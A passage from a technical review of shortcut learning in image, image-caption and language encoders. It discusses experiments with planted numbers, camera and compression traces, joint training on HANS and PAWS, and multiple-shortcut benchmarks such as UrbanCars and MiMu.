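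They also replaced the vote with a combination of routes learned from labelled data. This can filter out poor routes, but it could also favour a shortcut. If one route relies on a superficial feature that works in the labelled scenes, the learned combination will tend to give that route more weight, including when it produces targets for scenes where the feature fails.

### Agreement compared with a shared encoder

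Heads that share an encoder can still disagree, because one head can use the part of the representation that describes the ball while another ignores it. *TriangleNet* (2022), which describes a method for labelling image pixels, notes that many studies have found such disagreement, because ordinary joint training doesn't enforce agreement. Zamir and colleagues measured it directly and found that the consistency energy of their network with a shared encoder stayed well above that of the networks they trained for consistency.

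The two forms of consensus therefore constrain different things.

| | Shared encoder | Penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match | Nothing, but one representation must serve every head | Predictions of the same property |
| What stays free | The heads' answers can contradict each other | The predictors can use different representations |
| A shortcut that helps one predictor | Kept if there is room | Penalised on data where it makes the predictions differ |
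| A shortcut that helps all predictors | Kept | Kept, and sometimes favoured |

An engineer can add a disagreement penalty to an encoder with several heads. In PASE, for example, they could calculate MFCCs from the spectrum head's output and penalise any difference from the MFCC head's output. But both targets contain the offset that the recording channel adds. The penalty would rise if only one head left the offset out, so it would encourage both to keep it.

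Recording the same sentence simultaneously on two different microphones would give more useful views. A classifier that relied on the microphone would tend to classify the two recordings differently, so the penalty would discourage this shortcut without any labels. It would not discourage reliance on features that the recordings share, such as room echo. It also acts only on the classifier's answers, so the representation could still contain information about the microphone.

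Zamir, Leordeanu, Haller and their colleagues measured accuracy and agreement, but did not plant a shortcut in their data. A direct test would plant the same shortcut in one view in some runs and in both views in others, then measure worst-group accuracy with and without the penalty. If the arithmetic above is right, the penalty should raise worst-group accuracy in the one-view runs when the unlabelled data include cases where the shortcut fails, and leave it unchanged or lower it in the two-view runs.

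## Tests of encoders trained on several objectives

Few studies measure a known superficial feature in encoders that differ only in their number of training objectives. When researchers planted a shortcut in images and captions, a second objective helped the encoder learn other features, but the encoder still performed far worse than one trained without the shortcut. There is good evidence that training data and image alterations affect the camera and compression traces in current vision encoders, but almost none on whether the number of objectives does. In language, joint training helped mainly by making better use of rare examples that contradict a shortcut.

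### A number planted in images and captions

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) used models that encode images and captions separately. A contrastive loss (InfoNCE) trains the two encoders to give an image and its caption similar representations. The researchers gave each image a unique number, overlaid it on the image in handwritten digits, and added it to the end of each of the image's five captions. The encoders could then match images with captions using only the numbers.

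They fine-tuned CLIP, which had already been trained on a very large collection of images and captions, and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. The test was to find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. For each direction, they measured how often the right answer was among the top 1, 5 and 10 results, then added the six percentages to get a score out of 600.

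Both models got perfect scores when the test data contained numbers. Without numbers, VSE++ did no better than guessing, and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, so its pre-training had not protected it. Putting the numbers in only the images or only the captions did not harm CLIP and barely harmed VSE++. The damage therefore came from the numbers being useful for matching images to captions, not from their hiding anything important in the images.

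Bleeker and colleagues also varied how many different numbers they used. The more they used, the worse the models did when tested without them, but a single number shared by every pair had no effect on CLIP. This fits the earlier calculation for InfoNCE, in which a trace unique to each recording was a more dangerous shortcut than a microphone shared by many recordings.

The collapse of VSE++ was worse than their theory predicts. They argue that contrastive training drops details that only some of an image's captions mention, such as the colour of a car. But VSE++ also failed to learn what all five captions had in common.

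#### Adding a second objective

The researchers then added an objective called latent target decoding. A head receives the caption's representation and is trained to predict the representation that Sentence-BERT, a separate pre-trained language network, gives the same caption. The planted number carries no information about the caption's meaning, so the caption encoder has to keep some of the content. The image encoder has no such head, but its output has to resemble the caption's, so training also pushes it to represent the content.

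The comparison method was Robinson and colleagues' implicit feature modification, which weakens whatever features the encoder is currently using. It changes the contrastive task without requiring the encoder to predict anything new. The table gives the scores, averaged over three runs, on test data that contained no numbers.

| Model and data set | Trained without numbers | With numbers, matching only | With numbers, caption prediction added | With numbers, features altered |
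|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

The second objective recovered two thirds of what VSE++ had lost on Flickr30k, but only a fifth on MS-COCO. It recovered about a quarter of what CLIP had lost on each data set. Altering the features recovered about half of what CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and a quarter on MS-COCO, but did not help VSE++. The shares for altered features were calculated using a repeat of the matching-only runs, which gave similar scores. So a second objective was not necessary for a network that already had good features, but it was the only one of the two methods that helped a network trained from scratch.

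This is good evidence that an added objective can prevent a shortcut from crowding out everything else, but it does not show that the shortcut disappeared, because Bleeker and colleagues did not probe the representations for the number. An encoder that kept both the number and the content could also have scored 274.6.

Sentence-BERT complicates the comparison because it brings in knowledge from its own training text. But on data without planted numbers, predicting its output raised VSE++'s score by only 10.6 points on Flickr30k and 6.7 on MS-COCO, and didn't help CLIP. A general benefit of that size can't explain gains of 271 and 71 points. With the numbers present, though, the matching loss did little to make VSE++ learn content, so VSE++ depended much more on Sentence-BERT. An objective with a poorer target might have recovered less.

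### Camera and compression traces in vision encoders

Photographs also carry traces that nobody added on purpose. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds in 47 encoders. Processing traces come from compressing, sharpening or resizing an image file, and acquisition traces come from the camera and its settings. Most are hard or impossible to see, unlike many of the stain differences between hospitals.

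Twenty-four of the encoders, including CLIP, learned to match images with captions. Eleven learned from ImageNet class labels. The other twelve, from the DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo v3 families, are self-supervised and learned from images alone.

To test for processing traces, the researchers altered each image at random, so its subject gave no clue to the alteration, and trained a linear probe to identify the alteration. To test for cameras, they used Flickr photographs whose camera was recorded. They put different photographers in the training and test data, and covered the middle 95% of each picture so that the probe could hardly use its subject.

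| Probe | Chance | Image-caption encoders | Class-label encoders | Self-supervised encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, 6 settings | 16.7% | Above 80% for the best | High for many, mostly of the ConvNeXt design | Generally the lowest |
| Camera maker, 9 makers | 11.1% | All above 20%, some above 30% | Some below 20% | None above 30% |

The differences between groups were smaller for cameras than for compression, and self-supervised encoders did best on a few camera settings. The groups also overlapped in how much the camera affects distances between representations. Of the ten images closest to a given photograph, 70.0% came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not) for one CLIP encoder, 59.0% for SigLIP (another image-caption encoder), 58.3% for MoCo v3, and 54.1% for DINOv2. The researchers did not cover the pictures in this test, so some of the similarity may come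 from what people photograph with their phones.

#### The effect on recognition

Ramos and colleagues then checked whether these traces affect recognition. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the stored images closest to it. In one version of the test, the stored images from the wrong classes had the same compression as the test image, while those from the right class had different compression. Accuracy fell for many encoders, most for the image-caption group and least for the self-supervised group.

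Accuracy was usually only slightly below normal when all the stored images had one compression setting and the test image had another. Robustness to compression is usually tested this way, and such a test would not have revealed the problem. A trace does the most harm when it makes the wrong classes look more similar to the test image than the right one.

The researchers also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other among competing photographs. All 47 encoders did worse when the competing photographs came from the same type of camera as the given one. One encoder was nearly perfect when they came from the other type, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type.

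#### What explains the difference between encoders

The self-supervised methods all heavily alter their training images, for example by changing the colours or blurring them, and this is a more likely explanation for the group's results than the consensus claim about training on several objectives. DINOv2 does train on two objectives, one for whole images and one for hidden patches, but DINO and MoCo v3 are in the same group and each train on only one.

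Ramos and colleagues tested this by training an image-caption encoder on about 15 million images, with and without colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring. These alterations greatly reduced how well a probe could identify the processing and how much the processing affected recognition. They had a smaller and less consistent effect on camera traces. The alterations can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP doesn't use heavy alterations but still carries less information about JPEG compression than other image-caption encoders.

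SigLIP 2 would be a more relevant case because it adds captioning and self-supervised objectives to image-caption matching. The 47 encoders include two versions of it, but the researchers discuss them only as part of the image-caption group. Even a clear difference between SigLIP and SigLIP 2 would be hard to attribute to the added objectives, because other parts of the training also changed.

The study included no encoder trained to reproduce the outputs of several existing encoders, called teachers. Such training is a form of joint training with one head for each teacher. By the earlier reasoning, an encoder trained this way would have to keep any camera trace that affects even one teacher's output, if it has enough capacity. Nobody seems to have tested this.

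#### Correlations in the training data

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found a cause in the data, which is that subjects and cameras are correlated in large image collections. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. An encoder trained to predict captions can therefore use lens effects as a clue.

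They first compared encoders trained on two versions of ImageNet. They measured how strongly an image's compression is associated with its class using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It was 0.047 for the smaller version and 0.067 for the larger, and encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces. The comparison is weak by itself, because the two versions also differ in number of images and classes.

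The controlled experiment is much stronger. The researchers recompressed the smaller version of ImageNet using 22 settings and assigned one setting to each class. They then varied the share of images that received their class's setting, from none to all. The remaining images received a random setting. When compression and class were unrelated, a probe on the trained encoder could identify the compression setting only slightly better than chance. The probe's accuracy and the effect of compression on recognition both increased as the correlation grew.

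Resizing, the camera maker and the lens aperture also became easier to identify from the encoder's output, although the researchers had changed only the compression. They infer that the encoder had learned to respond to fine pixel detail in general. Strong correlations between compression and class lowered recognition accuracy on ordinary test images, but raised it on test images with the same correlation as the training images.

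A similar experiment used three sets of 6.4 million captioned images each, selected so that the link between subject and camera settings was strong, natural or weak (Cramér's V of 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166). The stronger the link, the more the camera type interfered when the encoder was used to find a matching photograph. The results for probes were less clear.

All these encoders were trained on a single objective. Changing the data alone changed how strongly the same objective rewarded a trace, so any comparison of one objective with several has to use the same data.

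#### Two ways to reduce the traces

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained with ImageNet's class labels. The first added colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring to the usual alterations of the training images. The second, applied after training, added a linear layer to the frozen encoder. They trained this layer to keep its output close to the original representation while preventing a linear classifier from using that output to identify an image's JPEG compression.

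The first three columns of the next table show probe accuracy, and the fourth shows ordinary recognition accuracy. The last two show distraction, the gap in accuracy between tests where the trace helps and tests where it misleads.

| Encoder | JPEG probe | Resizing probe | Camera maker probe | Recognition | JPEG distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% | | | |
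| Ordinary training | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| More alterations | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Together, the remedies removed most of the distraction from compression and more than half of the distraction from cameras, and they lowered recognition accuracy by 1.7 points. But the probes still did clearly better than chance.

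If the added linear layer doesn't merge any directions in the representation, another linear layer can undo it, so the information is still there. The lower probe accuracy could then mean only that the traces are harder to find with a given amount of training. An engineer could check this by training a stronger probe for longer.

The added alterations also improved accuracy on three changed versions of ImageNet, from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted photographs, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic renderings and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. This doesn't show that removing the traces caused the gains, because training on grey, blurred pictures also prepares an encoder better for recognising sketches, whether or not it still represents information about the camera.

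Giving every file the same compression may not be enough to remove the traces. When Stojnić and colleagues trained an encoder on computer-generated images saved with one fixed setting, probes still identified compression with 29.9% accuracy and resizing with 61.6%. They suggest that image generators reproduce the traces in their training data. Compressing real images at random worked better because it broke the link between compression and class.

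The choice of layer also matters. In an ordinary ResNet-50, probes detected the traces best in the third of five blocks and less well in later ones, so a representation from the middle of a network may contain more of these traces than one from the last layer. When compression was strongly linked to class, however, probe accuracy kept rising through the last block.

### Joint training in language models

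Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared joint and single-task training in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They used two tasks where shared words are a misleading clue. The inference task uses MultiNLI, where one sentence usually follows from the other if they share many words. In the paraphrase task, a model predicts whether two questions mean the same thing, and pairs with exactly the same words usually do.

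Two harder test sets contain pairs for which this clue fails. HANS has pairs such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", where the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. PAWS has pairs that use the same words in a different order and often mean different things. In one pair, the first question asks whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and the second swaps "smart" and "dumb".

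The researchers fine-tuned two pre-trained language encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. For joint training, they added other inference and paraphrase datasets and gave each dataset its own linear head. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Encoder and training | Inference, ordinary test | HANS | Paraphrase, ordinary test | PAWS |
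|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one task | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, joint | 83.7% | 68.2% | 91.3% | 45.9% |
| RoBERTa, one task | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, joint | 86.4% | 72.8% | 91.7% | 51.7% |

Joint training raised accuracy on PAWS by 9 to 10 points for both encoders, several times the variation between runs. On HANS, it helped BERT but not RoBERTa, and the gain for BERT is less certain than Tu and colleagues report. They give the standard deviation of the single-task score as 0.2 in one table and 3.4 in another, and their scores for separate parts of HANS fit the larger figure better. With a standard deviation of 3.4, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02, whereas they report one below 0.001.

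After joint training, BERT classified 45.9% of the PAWS pairs correctly, while random guessing would have given 50%, so most of its reliance on shared words evidently remained.

#### The role of rare counterexamples

To find out why joint training helped, the researchers removed examples from the training data. The paraphrase data contained about 364,000 pairs, of which 228 used exactly the same words but had different meanings. Removing these 228 lowered the jointly trained BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% of single-task training. Removing 228 pairs at random lowered it only to 44.3%.

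The counterexamples in the other tasks mattered much less. Removing 727 of them from the inference data lowered accuracy to 44.3%, close to the 45.0% after removing as many examples at random. Leaving out all of HANS, which the joint training for paraphrases had included, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. The added data therefore seems to have made the encoder better at learning from the few cases in the original task where shared words mislead, since supplying more such cases was not the main way it helped.

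The results on HANS fit this explanation. HANS has three types of misleading pair, and 85% of the counterexamples in the training data resemble the same type. Joint training raised BERT's accuracy on that type from 75.8% to 89.5%, but by less than 3 points on either of the other two.

Tu and colleagues don't report how single-task training does on PAWS without the 228 pairs, so the remaining benefit of joint training could be larger than the 2 points between 36.1% and 38.2%. They did run such a test for inference, where removing the examples that most strongly contradict the clue, up to 6.4% of the training data, lowered most pre-trained encoders to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not.

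This differs from the mechanism in the consensus claim. The added tasks didn't make shared words useless to the encoder, and they couldn't replace counterexamples. Joint training may make better use of a few counterexamples already in a data set, but these experiments give little reason to expect an improvement if there are none.

#### More data, longer training or better pre-training

Joint training used more data than single-task training, as well as more tasks. For the paraphrase task, it added about 970,000 examples to the original 364,000. The study did not include a control that added the same amount of data from a single task, which would show whether the variety of tasks mattered.

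Joint training also used batches of 16 examples from the main task instead of 32, so each pass through the data involved twice as many updates. The extra updates could matter, because BERT's accuracy on the counterexamples in HANS rose until about the tenth pass, while its accuracy on ordinary inference pairs levelled off after about the third. Still, the single-task runs lasted 20 passes, so they had probably gained most of the benefit of longer training.

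Better pre-training improved accuracy on HANS more than joint training did. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised single-task accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.7 for joint training. On PAWS, joint training helped more, with a gain of 9.8 points compared with 6.5 from RoBERTa. Kulkarni and colleagues combined a second objective with an L1 penalty and raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by about 2 points, though they tested a different misleading clue.

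### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

Most of these experiments examine one superficial feature at a time. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied several at once in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car, a background and another object. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the other object (a fire hydrant or a cow, for instance) each match the type of car 95% of the time. For a given type of car, the two vary independently.

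In the experiments, methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut, either the background or the object, often increased reliance on the other. To see how this can happen, suppose the car's shape indicates its type correctly 90% of the time (an invented figure). The best classifier for the training data adds up the three clues, with a weight of 2.20 for the car and 2.94 each for the background and the object. If an engineer then randomises the backgrounds, the background's weight falls to zero.

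| Images | Share of training set | Accuracy with both shortcuts | Accuracy after randomising backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts point to the right answer | 90.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the background misleads | 4.75% | 90% | 100% |
| Only the object misleads | 4.75% | 90% | 0% |
| Both mislead | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |

When the background still influenced the answer, it cancelled out a misleading object, so the shape of the car decided the answer. Without that influence, the object outweighs the car's shape every time, even though the object's own weight hasn't changed. A test that changed only the backgrounds would show complete success.

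In joint training, an added objective may make one shortcut less useful while leaving another that helps every head. The engineer will notice this only if the test includes both shortcuts, so it is worth measuring every suspected superficial feature again after each change.

#### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that had gone unnoticed in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the factories' web pages, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. To test whether models relied on the watermark, the researchers laid a similar one over every validation picture.

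The overall accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Training | Overall accuracy without watermark | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons |
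|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels, images in altered styles | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3, then a linear classifier | 74.6% | −20.7 | +44 |
| ViT-H/14 | Filling in hidden patches, then fine-tuning | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, without training on ImageNet | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |

The second row gives mixed evidence of one shortcut replacing another. The network was trained on images with artificial textures, which discourages reliance on texture. Compared with the ordinary network, the watermark had a larger effect on cartons but a smaller effect on overall accuracy. The validation set has 50 carton pictures, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is six pictures.

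Larger models and models with more training data generally relied less on the watermark, but all of them still relied on it to some extent. Comparisons between encoders trained on one objective and encoders trained on several therefore need to match size and training data, which the comparisons of PASE+ with larger encoders did not do. CLIP had learned from web images, which can carry the same kind of watermark, so a different source of data didn't guarantee that the shortcut was absent.

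By contrast, Stojnić and colleagues found that training their added layer to remove traces of compression also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. The results probably differ because compression, resizing and cameras all leave traces in fine pixel detail, so an encoder that uses less of that detail picks up less of each. A background and a cow have little in common, so an encoder can ignore one while using the other. The researchers didn't test whether removing the pixel traces increased reliance on visible features such as backgrounds.

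#### Strong and weak shortcuts

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on versions of the same pictures that contained different clues, then tested the classifiers with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Classifiers trained on isolated objects generally did best. Those trained with backgrounds did worst, and those trained with watermarks did better, so the researchers call the background a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one.

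Classifiers trained with both shortcuts scored in between, so adding a second shortcut made them more accurate on changed images than training with the background alone. This fits the UrbanCars table, where a second shortcut can correct the first when only one of them misleads. Removing the weak shortcut can therefore make a classifier worse if the strong one remains.

The method doesn't require knowing which shortcuts are present. It trains one network with a loss that combines cross-entropy with the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, to discourage confident mistakes. A second network then learns from the same labels and the first network's outputs. During training, the method hides random parts of the second network's attention (the weights that determine which words or image patches it uses most) and aligns the rest with the first network's attention.

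Zhao and colleagues report better accuracy on changed data in language inference, fact checking and image classification, without a loss on ordinary data. The method's several losses all concern the same label, so it is not joint training on different tasks. A shortcut that is always right in training lowers both the squared error and the cross-entropy, and the second network can learn it from the first. Hiding parts of the attention may force the network to use more of the input, but it also acts as a general regulariser. To tell these effects apart, the researchers would have to compare the method with ordinary regularisation that raises accuracy by the same amount, then measure reliance on each shortcut separately.
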